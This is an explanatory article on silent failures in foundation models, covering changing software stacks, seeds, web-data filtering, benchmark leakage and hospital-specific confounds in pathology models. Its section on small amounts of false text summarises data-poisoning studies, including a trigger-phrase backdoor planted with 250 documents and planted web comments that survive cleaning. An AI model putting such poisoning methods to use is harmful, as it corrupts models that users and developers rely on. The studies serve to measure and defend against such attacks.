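# Silent failures in foundation models: uncurated data, changing software and randomness

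## What a silent failure is and where one can start

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once on a broad mixture of data and then reuse for many different tasks. The best-known ones produce text, while others forecast the weather, estimate the properties of materials or replace computationally demanding physics simulations. Reusing a model saves a lot of computing, but any defect from the original training carries over into every later application. In a silent failure, the program keeps running instead of crashing and measurements look normal, but the results are wrong or worse than they should be.

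### The National Academies' claim

*Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a National Academies report on how the US Department of Energy should use these models, raises concerns about silent failures. Developers often train the models on "massive, uncurated data sets", the committee wrote, with software that keeps changing and training routines that depend on chance. Developers collect uncurated data in bulk and filter it automatically, without checking each item for accuracy or origin. According to the committee, the variability from all three sources introduces silent failure modes, which could matter in nuclear safety evaluations, the qualification of advanced materials and planning for resilient infrastructure.

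Reusing a model adds to the problem. Engineers might apply one model to the flow of coolant through a reactor core and then, with very little retraining, to maps of geographic risk. Unless somebody has documented the original data, the adaptation and each version of the model, an auditor cannot trace where a particular prediction came from.

Neither the committee's passage on reproducibility nor the work it cites gives a documented incident. For the sentence about data, software and chance, the committee cited Laine, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues (2021), *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis*, a perspective article on neural networks that clean up or segment microscope images. The article supports part of the sentence. Laine and colleagues advise scientists to report the version of every tool, because "each update may lead to varying performance on the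 same data", and warn that a network can add artefacts to an image without the user noticing. But they do not discuss foundation models, web-scale data or random seeds, and they measured no silent failures. *Assessing the reproducibility of a bioimage analysis workflow* describes a later case of missing records in the same field. Researchers who wanted to rerun a published analysis of tissue flow in fruit flies needed help from its authors, but wrote to several of them and got no response.

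The citation for high-stakes domains is weaker, because the cited paper has little in common with the committee's sentence beyond the words "failure mode". It is a 2018 conference paper by Tian and colleagues on machine learning and the failure modes of nuclear systems. The failures in that paper happen in the plant, an experimental accelerator-driven system with lead-bismuth coolant, and machine-learning classifiers detect them.

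The claim is still a reasonable inference from how people build these models, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, mostly research on software bugs and the training of neural networks.

### What counts as silent

The lack of an error message does not by itself make a failure silent. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture on practice at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a training job that ran for 37 steps and then stopped writing to its log. No part of the program reported a fault, but the time since the last log entry was being measured, and it reached a value that no healthy run would produce. A separate watchdog program, set to kill any job whose log had been idle for 30 minutes, ended the run and restarted it on a different set of machines.

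Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a stricter definition. Let $M_1, \dots, M_n$ be the measurements that a team actually uses, such as benchmark scores, error rates and response times, and let $R_i$ be the range of values of $M_i$ that a healthy system could produce. In slightly simplified notation, a system in state $s$ is detectable as faulty if

$$\delta(s) = 1 \quad \text{where } \delta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_i(s) \notin R_i \text{ for at least one } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

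A silent failure is then a state in which the system is failing and $\delta(s) = 0$.

On this definition, whether a fault is silent depends on both the fault and the measurements. The same bug can be silent in one laboratory and obvious in another that runs one more test. Silence also depends on how much the scores of healthy models vary. If randomness in training moves a benchmark score by a point in either direction, a bug that lowers the score by half a point leaves it within the healthy range, and nobody can detect the bug from that score alone. Randomness in training therefore changes the model and also makes other faults harder to find.

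The definition depends on being able to say what counts as failing, which is difficult for software. A crash is a failure in any program, but *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent bugs have no such universal criterion, because the correct result depends on the function's purpose, its inputs and the context of the call. Testers therefore have to construct a separate check for each use.

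Bajaj calls a failure "incidental" if an available but unused test would have caught it, and "structural" if no function of the available signals could reveal it. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This failure was incidental because anyone could have computed diversity from those same outputs. By contrast, when a model predicts the behaviour of a material nobody has made yet, no further statistic on its outputs can settle whether the prediction is true. For this reason, the National Academies committee concluded that AI for science will need more physical experiments.

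Structural and incidental failures are not always easy to tell apart. Bajaj's main example of a structural failure is a bug in TRL, a Hugging Face library for reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's outputs and shift its weights towards the better ones. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the code should have computed the ratio between the probabilities that the current model and a reference model assign to it. Under one setting, it instead used the average ratio over the whole sequence when correcting a penalty term. If two tokens have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1 and the correction for both disappears. The loss fell and the rewards rose as expected, so the bug went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect the bug, and a team could run one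 on numbers it already has, so the failure looks incidental by the paper's own definition.

### From raw data to a working model

A model goes through several stages before anyone uses it, and something can vary at each one. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) released the data, code and training logs for six language models, so anyone can inspect the whole sequence for those models.

It begins with collecting data. Four of the six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, far more than a team of people could read. The corpus includes web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and about 10 trillion of the tokens are synthetic, meaning software generated them for training. Web pages change, so downloading the same addresses later can give different text. Foreman lists freshly scraped data files among the things that break an otherwise repeatable run. Most developers disclose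 little about this stage. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the documentation of 27 open-weight releases, whose weights anyone can download. Twenty-three gave the size of the training data, five documented how the developers acquired it, and none provided enough information for an outsider to replicate it.

Programs then filter out unwanted material, convert the rest into tokens and blend the sources in chosen proportions. The filtering thresholds, tokenizer version and document order can all differ between two attempts to build the same data set. According to Foreman, even the way a team packs documents together changes the measured loss. The K2 Team chose its blend by predicting each candidate's benchmark scores. This is sensible, but a data error that affects no benchmark score won't affect the choice.

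Training starts with random initialisation, which sets a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to random values. The values are random because units with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never come to differ. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines these values and later random choices such as the order of the data. Seeds are easy to get wrong when training large models because they occupy many chips. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a bug in the code that splits individual weight matrices across chips. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that every chip in a group had received the same seed when each should have had its own. The team noticed only after a trillion tokens, when the model was doing worse than expected, and had to restart the run.

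In each training step the model receives a batch, a group of text sequences, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it did:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient $g$ lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the loss. The optimiser then moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. In the simplest case, the update is $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

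Argonne's two-billion-parameter model, AuroraGPT-2B, trained on 7.77 trillion tokens in 154,391 such steps, or about 50 million tokens a step, and finished at a loss of 2.03. With natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.03}$, about 13%, for the correct next token. An average over so many tokens can hide faults that affect only a few of them. A fault that adds 5 to the loss on one token in 10,000 raises the average by 0.0005, which is too small to notice on a graph. The loss also doesn't measure truth. A false statement that appears on thousands of web pages becomes easy to predict, and the loss falls as the model learns it.

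Engineers therefore also watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. In Argonne's attempts at an 80-billion-parameter model, it jumped to infinity one step before the loss broke down, while the loss was still flat. That failure was obvious, and the runs failed within about a dozen steps. Less obvious failures can arise when chips exchange partial results. *TTrace* (2025) describes eleven known silent bugs and three new ones in software for distributed training, including operations that received outdated inputs and chips that communicated in the wrong order.

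The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. To resume a run exactly, it must also save the optimiser's internal state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. For Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model, all of this takes up 232 gigabytes. Restarts are routine on large machines. Foreman cites 419 failures in 54 days during the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours. If a restart restores the weights but not the data position, the model may be trained on some text twice and other text never, without any error being reported. Developers also make choices at checkpoints. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints. For most of its models, it averaged the last few from the main training phase, then continued next-token training on more carefully selected data. Its largest model then went through a separate stage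 of reinforcement learning.

The finished weights still need a program to run them. A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge or rearrange calculations as it does so. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that earlier studies of silent bugs focused mostly on users' programs and libraries and neglected compilers. Developers often quantize the model too, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The K2 Team published 23 quantized builds of its six models, so two users of the same model may be running different weights.

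In serving, the last stage, software accepts requests from many users, groups them into batches and returns the outputs. The prompt template, numerical precision and batch composition can vary from day to day, even though the weights stay fixed. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Faults in the serving framework were the largest group, at 30.6%. Another 19.4% came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic, not from mistakes in the program's logic.

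### The software stack and its updates

The stages above run on layers of software called the software stack. The user's script, at the top, calls a training library, which divides the work among chips. The library calls a general framework such as PyTorch, which computes the gradients. The framework relies on the layers below it, which are the compiler, the numerical libraries that multiply matrices and pass data between chips, and the drivers that control the hardware. Different organisations maintain different layers, on their own schedules. They update them often because new chips need new code, a faster routine saves money on every later run, and bugs and security holes need fixing.

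Argonne keeps a modified version of the training library torchtitan for the Intel chips in its Aurora supercomputer, and Foreman counted 46 rounds of merging in upstream changes over seven weeks. Any of them could have changed the sequence of random numbers. After each merge, the team runs 50 training steps under fixed conditions and checks that the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use exactly match those of the previous version. If they differ, the team looks for the change responsible. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the new result is worse, and a fault that only unusual data triggers may not appear within 50 steps.

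The layers around the model deserve this attention. *torchtest2* (2026) evaluates a tool that checks PyTorch models before training. Of the 28 cases it reproduced, 13 raised an error on their own, nine were silent bugs, and six were user questions rather than bugs. Six of the nine silent bugs lay outside the model, where the tool could not find them. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and their labels independently, so the model trained on wrong answers. In a second collection, 15 of 18 silent training errors were outside what the tool could check. Both samples are small, and other researchers assembled them for their own purposes, so the proportions may not hold for the bugs that foundation-model developers meet. But both suggest that inspecting only the model would miss most silent bugs.

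### Variation, lower quality and harm

A difference between two outputs is not necessarily a failure. The National Academies committee rightly calls different outputs for the same input a barrier to reproducibility, but many such differences are harmless. For example, a chatbot may phrase a correct answer in two ways. Whether a numerical difference is harmless depends on how the number is used. Suppose two runs of a model put an alloy's melting point at 1,412 and 1,413 degrees. Most engineers would not care, but if a specification requires at least 1,413, the alloy passes on one run and fails on the other.

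Reduced quality means that results have become worse against some reference, such as measured values or an earlier version's scores. *Ekka* lists "inconsistent output", meaning different results for identical inputs, separately from "accuracy regression", meaning text that looks fine but scores lower on standard tests. Comparing two outputs is enough to detect inconsistency, but detecting reduced quality requires knowing the right answers, which in research the model was often supposed to provide.

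A wrong result does harm only once someone acts on it. A single bad output is enough, so harm can occur even when average quality has not changed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of Bajaj's cases, a New York attorney filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. A search of a legal database would have exposed all six. The case involves a foundation model, but nobody has traced the invented decisions to a bad data file, an update or an unlucky seed, and Bajaj grants that the model behaved as such models do. Another of Bajaj's cases, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was conventional accounting software dating from 1999, although Bajaj describes it as an AI failure. Its faulty accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

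## Errors in web text that benchmarks do not show

Language models learn mostly from text on web pages. Developers clean this text automatically, but the cleaning can leave false statements in and can also damage correct text.

### From web crawl to training corpus

The usual starting point for a training corpus is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation collects with crawlers. The archive covers only part of the web. The crawler gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, and the Mozilla Foundation notes that coverage leans strongly towards English. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech so that researchers can study it. Removing unwanted material is therefore up to whoever builds the corpus.

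The Allen Institute for AI described this work in detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open language models. The developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024. Each page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it, so a program called an extractor has to separate the main text from menus, adverts and layout instructions. Simple rules then discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are very short or long, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. A small classifier estimates each page's language, and the developers kept only the English pages.

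Next they removed exact copies, then near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. They kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-copies. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one copy of each.

| Stage | Documents left | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 252.6 billion | Pages the crawler never reached |
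| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion | Correct pages that are short, full of symbols or not in English |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | The number of sites that carried a text |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | An older version that was right where the latest is wrong |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | A definition or warning that many pages share |
| Selection for training | 3.15 billion | Pages with low quality scores or on topics with little weight |

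To choose among the remaining pages, the developers sorted them into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. The quality score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish ordinary web text from a set of preferred examples, including chatbot conversations and simple explanations from an online forum. The score measures how closely a page resembles those examples, so a clear, well-organised article with the wrong drug dose could score higher than a clumsy one with the right dose.

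The last step is to set mixing weights, which determine how much of each source the model trains on. The developers trained many tiny models on different blends and fitted formulas that predict benchmark results from the blend. They searched for the blend with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source could repeat. The resulting corpus had 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. This method has the same weakness as the K2 Team's.

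A separate process reduced the academic PDFs from 238 million documents to 108 million. Among other things, the developers discarded documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. This probably removed many badly converted files, but it could also have removed data supplements to good papers. The Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023, so it lacks any corrections editors made in the 21 months before the web crawl ended.

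### Two builds of the same crawl

Changing the tool that extracts text from web pages changes most of the corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) processed the same crawl with three popular extractors and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one. The filters run on the extracted text, so a page can fail when one extractor leaves its menus in and pass when another removes them. Resiliparse yielded 193 billion tokens, and jusText yielded 124 billion.

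Models with seven billion parameters had similar scores on a standard collection of language tests (42.6, 41.9 and 41.2). Repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about as much, so Li and colleagues attributed such differences to chance. They then added pages with many data tables to the training text and asked the models questions about Wikipedia tables. The Resiliparse model scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

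The extracted pages suggest that this happens because jusText generally deletes tables, Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, and Resiliparse sometimes runs neighbouring columns together. A team that looked only at the general score would have no reason to prefer one extractor, even if it needed those tables to build a model for materials research. In Bajaj's terms, this failure is incidental because anyone could run an existing test of table reading.

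Corpora with the same name can also differ. The original *Dolma* (2024), a predecessor of the Olmo 3 data, used plain text that Common Crawl had already extracted, and its developers removed duplicates by web address and by paragraph. They noted that a negligible amount of data might be missing because some downloads failed too many times. Anyone who repeated the process from the written description would probably lose different pages. Even the training mix released with Olmo 3 is a reconstruction of the data sampled during training.

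### How a scanning error became a scientific term

Software that reads across columns may also have produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which is meaningless but resembles the name of a common technique, scanning electron microscopy. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym flagged the phrase in November 2022 in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in waste water. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, found more examples and suggested that the phrase came from a two-column article published in 1959. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that ignores the gap between columns would join them.

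Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two scanned papers from the 1950s, both in *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also identified an unrelated source, two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 that used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, apparently because of a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

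Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and concluded that the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl.

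This is good evidence that the phrase got into the models, but how it got there is less certain. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, so it may also have memorised more rare phrases. Prompting with a passage from one of the 1950s papers also makes the phrase unusually likely, so a model could complete that passage wrongly and still write "scanning electron microscopy" almost everywhere else.

It is hardest to show that models have put the phrase back into new articles. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, which had become more common during the 2020s. But some authors may have made the same translation error or copied from earlier papers. One investigator matched the ibuprofen paper to an advertisement for authorship, which suggests that it came from a paper mill, a business that sells fake research articles. Neither investigation shows that a model wrote any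 particular paper.

Reviewers and editors missed the phrase as well. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing several problems, and another publisher corrected the phrase in a second paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier had published the phrase in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria. It at first defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

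### Small amounts of false text

When an error is accidental, like this one, researchers usually have no clean version of the model for comparison. They can set up a comparison by planting false text in a copy of the training data, which is called data poisoning.

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues altered the Pile, a widely used corpus that includes medical text from PubMed. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation in about 2,000 articles, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reported that, with the same share of false text, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is an increase and the second is a share of all answers. TechSpot also reported that models trained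 on the false articles produced more harmful text on medical topics that those articles had not covered.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that standard benchmark scores did not change after the poisoning. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, also reported that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to detect it. The researchers altered a copy of the Pile and did not tamper with GPT-4 or Llama 2, which NYU Langone's summary also mentions. A medical exam can easily miss this kind of damage because few of its questions may concern the affected topic, and detecting a small rise in errors requires a large test.

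The training loss helps to explain how so little text can matter. Suppose that a context, such as "the usual dose of this drug is", occurs $N$ times in the corpus and that the continuation $x$ follows it $n(x)$ times. This context contributes

$$-\sum_x n(x)\log p(x)$$

to the total loss, which is smallest when $p(x) = n(x)/N$. The size of the rest of the corpus doesn't appear in the result. If only ten pages mention the drug and four give the wrong dose, the ideal prediction gives the wrong dose a probability of 40%, however many trillions of tokens the model sees on other subjects. Real models don't fit each context separately. What they learn in one context affects similar ones, which is consistent with the harm on other medical topics.

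It is less clear how the danger changes as models grow. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They assumed that 20 times as much data would require 20 times as many articles. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for another kind of defect and found that it did not hold.

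The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were designed to create a backdoor that made the models write gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so an ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

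Both patterns of growth could be right, each for a different kind of defect. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't change what usually follows it. But a larger corpus contains more true statements about vaccines, which compete with the false ones. The figure of 250 may therefore not apply to medical misinformation.

Souly and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The threshold may also depend on the set-up, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text varies with its size and with how far its training has progressed.

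Planted text also has to survive data cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated this for comments on web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), using filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with preserved comments then passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates give about 0.13% of all pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data pool.

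Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over its rival. Before instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests, the bias was roughly as strong in large models as in small ones. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Instruction tuning may therefore give larger models some protection against this kind of bias, at least in the range of sizes tested.

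### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark can also mislead when the model has already seen its questions. Many tests are public, and people copy and discuss them online, so crawlers collect them with the rest of the training text.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, searched training data for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. It estimated that the training data of OLMo 2 contained 24% of them word for word, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Models did better on the questions found in the OLMo 2 data than on the others. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 10.9 points higher in science and 14.2 points higher in the humanities.

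This is only a correlation, and questions that appear on many websites may be easier or concern better-known facts. But if leakage explained all of the 11-point gap on 24% of the questions, it would raise the overall score by about 2.6 points, more than the difference between the best and worst extractors in the general tests by Li and colleagues.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data for reworded versions of test questions, then fine-tuned models on synthetic rewordings at the rate it had found. On MuSR, a test of reasoning, scores rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions left out of the fine-tuning data. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions did not raise scores. On a programming test, exact copies raised scores on the copied questions by 17 points, while reworded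 copies raised scores on questions left out of training by 7 points. The models seem to have learned how to do well on these particular tests, which may not help much with other work.

Deleting exact copies of benchmark questions is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the answer. Olmo 3's duplicate removal compares wording, so it would miss a thoroughly rephrased question.

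Leakage can also hide other faults. Suppose leaked questions in a new version of a corpus raise a test score by three points, while a fault in extraction lowers it by two. The score goes up by one point, and the team concludes that the new version is better.

### Noise that stops training

Random noise can make training diverge, which is a much more obvious failure. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, mixed random tokens into clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each experiment with 20 seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose more than 0.5 above its lowest value and stayed there for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean text diverged, but many on noisy text did, especially in models with many layers. With 5% noise, a 35-layer model diverged in 15%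 of its runs.

Noise drawn from only five tokens caused more divergence than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary. This may explain why an earlier study by Ru and colleagues, which used the whole vocabulary, found only a modest rise in the loss. Zhang and colleagues could also tell whether noisy data or an excessive learning rate, another common cause, had made a run diverge. The largest attention logits, the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others, were much lower when noise was the cause.

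An engineer watching the loss would notice any of these divergences, but noise doesn't always cause one. In four runs of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, two diverged and two remained stable, and the only planned difference was the seed. A team whose seed gave a stable run might never learn about the noise. Even 5% noise is 5,000 times the share of false text in the vaccine experiment, and false statements in fluent English are unlikely to disturb the loss in this way.

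### What filtering and scale leave behind

Filters are very useful. The rules and language filter for Olmo 3 removed 84.6% of the original documents, and limits on symbols and repetition should catch much of the noise that makes training unstable. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning.

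Filters mostly measure the form of a text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" would also pass, since it is grammatical and usually appears in well-formed scientific prose.

The argument for scale is that people make different mistakes but tend to agree on the truth. With enough pages, the correct statement outnumbers each of the wrong ones, so it has the highest $n(x)/N$. This works well for facts such as the boiling point of water, but less well when many pages repeat one mistake from a common source. Removing duplicates helps with exact copies but leaves paraphrases. Scale also helps little with specialised subjects that only a few people have written about, and these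 make up much of science.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls screening by specialists impractical and too expensive. A keyword filter can remove a known error but, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, it would also remove the articles that explain the error.

Alber and colleagues instead checked the finished model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although about 19% of the answers it flagged were harmless. It depends on relationships already in the database, so it would be of little use for judging claims about a new drug.

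## Scientific training data whose sources differ in hidden ways

Scientific data sets are usually curated more carefully than web text, but large ones still combine data from several hospitals, computer programs or decades. Each source leaves its own traces in the data. If the sources also differ in how often each answer occurs, a model can score well by recognising the source while learning little about the subject.

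### A two-hospital example

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 tissue images to train a model to detect cancer. Hospital A treats referred patients, and 900 of its images show cancer. Hospital B mainly screens healthy people, and 100 of its images show cancer. The hospitals use different stains, so A's images are slightly more purple. One possible rule uses only colour and classifies every image with A's purple tint as cancer. Another uses only the shape of the cells and is right for 80% of images at either hospital.

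| Test images | Share with cancer at A and B | Accuracy of colour rule | Accuracy of cell-shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% and 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Balanced | 50% and 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Reversed | 10% and 90% | 10% | 80% |

Teams usually set aside part of the pooled data for testing, so they see only the top row, where the colour rule wins.

A model can also combine the two clues. Suppose that colour and cell shape are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Half of the pooled images show cancer, so Bayes' rule gives the odds of cancer as

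$$\frac{P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{colour, shape})}{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{colour, shape})} = \frac{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{cancer})}{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{healthy})} \times \frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{cancer})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{healthy})}.$$

A purple colour multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and healthy-looking cells multiply them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. A purple image with healthy-looking cells therefore has odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of cancer, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data ignores the cells. If cell shape were right 95% of the time, healthy-looking cells would multiply the odds by 1/19 and outweigh the colour. Such a shortcut therefore improves accuracy most in difficult tasks, such as predicting how long a patient will live, where the tissue gives only weak evidence.

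### Medical centres in tissue images

To diagnose cancer, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin sections, stains them and scans them, and every laboratory does this a little differently. Foundation models for pathology learn from millions of small tiles cut from these scans, without being given any diagnoses. They turn each tile into an embedding, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Other teams then train much smaller models on the embeddings for particular tasks. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this kind of pretraining rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images, including the effects of stains and scanners. This becomes a problem when a team trains a small model on data in which the medical centre and the diagnosis are correlated.

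*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) reports one of the first systematic tests, a comparison of ten publicly available models. The test used 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, covering five types of cancer and five centres. A simple classifier trained on the models' embeddings identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy but the type of cancer with 69–83%. The comparison is a little unfair because, as the researchers acknowledge, some tiles may not show enough to identify the cancer.

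The classification errors are better evidence. The researchers also classified each tile by its nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar embeddings. When the answer was wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. This check used only the two cancers with images from all five centres, so by chance 20% of the misleading neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

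To summarise such effects in one number, de Jong and colleagues defined a robustness index based on the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i t_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

For tile $i$, $t_i$ is the number of these neighbours with the same type of cancer, and $c_i$ is the number from the same centre. A score above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than a centre. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the original Phikon's 0.84, so newer versions were not always better.

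Several of the same researchers then helped build PathoROB, a larger benchmark that Kömen and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutions behind it, they tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and could identify the centre with 88–98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had learned to associate the tile's hospital with healthy tissue.

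PathoROB uses a revised index that runs from 0 to 1. It counts only the informative neighbours, which are those with the same biology but a different centre ($SO$) and those with different biology but the same centre ($OS$):

$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

A value of 0.5 means the two kinds of neighbour are equally common; on the older index, that value is 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a report on a prostate-cancer benchmark, gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models.

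Grisi and colleagues found that this index can leave out most of the data. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from two Dutch centres, only 10–46% of tiles counted towards a model's score, because most tiles' closest neighbours shared both their diagnosis and their centre. The researchers instead searched outwards from every tile until they had found five neighbours of each informative kind. They then compared the average distances to the two groups:

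$$m_i = \frac{d^{OS}_i - d^{SO}_i}{d^{OS}_i + d^{SO}_i}$$

A tile with a negative margin $m_i$ lies closer to tissue from its own centre with the opposite diagnosis than to tissue from other centres with the same diagnosis. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of tiles had a margin of zero or below, and for Hibou-L 99.3% did. CONCH had one of the two best median margins. Comparing the diagnostic accuracy of Hibou-L and CONCH would not reveal this difference, because embeddings from both models distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 97.1% accuracy.

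The researchers also ran the two-hospital experiment on real images, following a PathoROB procedure. They trained classifiers on sets that differed only in the strength of the link between centre and diagnosis, from none to complete, and tested them on balanced data. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93). Four models that process whole slides of prostate tissue lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of their above-chance accuracy, averaged over all strengths of the link. None failed as completely as the colour rule in the table, presumably because their embeddings also contain a strong signal from the tissue. A margin of this kind can only detect a source that somebody has labelled.

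### When a scanner changes a patient's prediction

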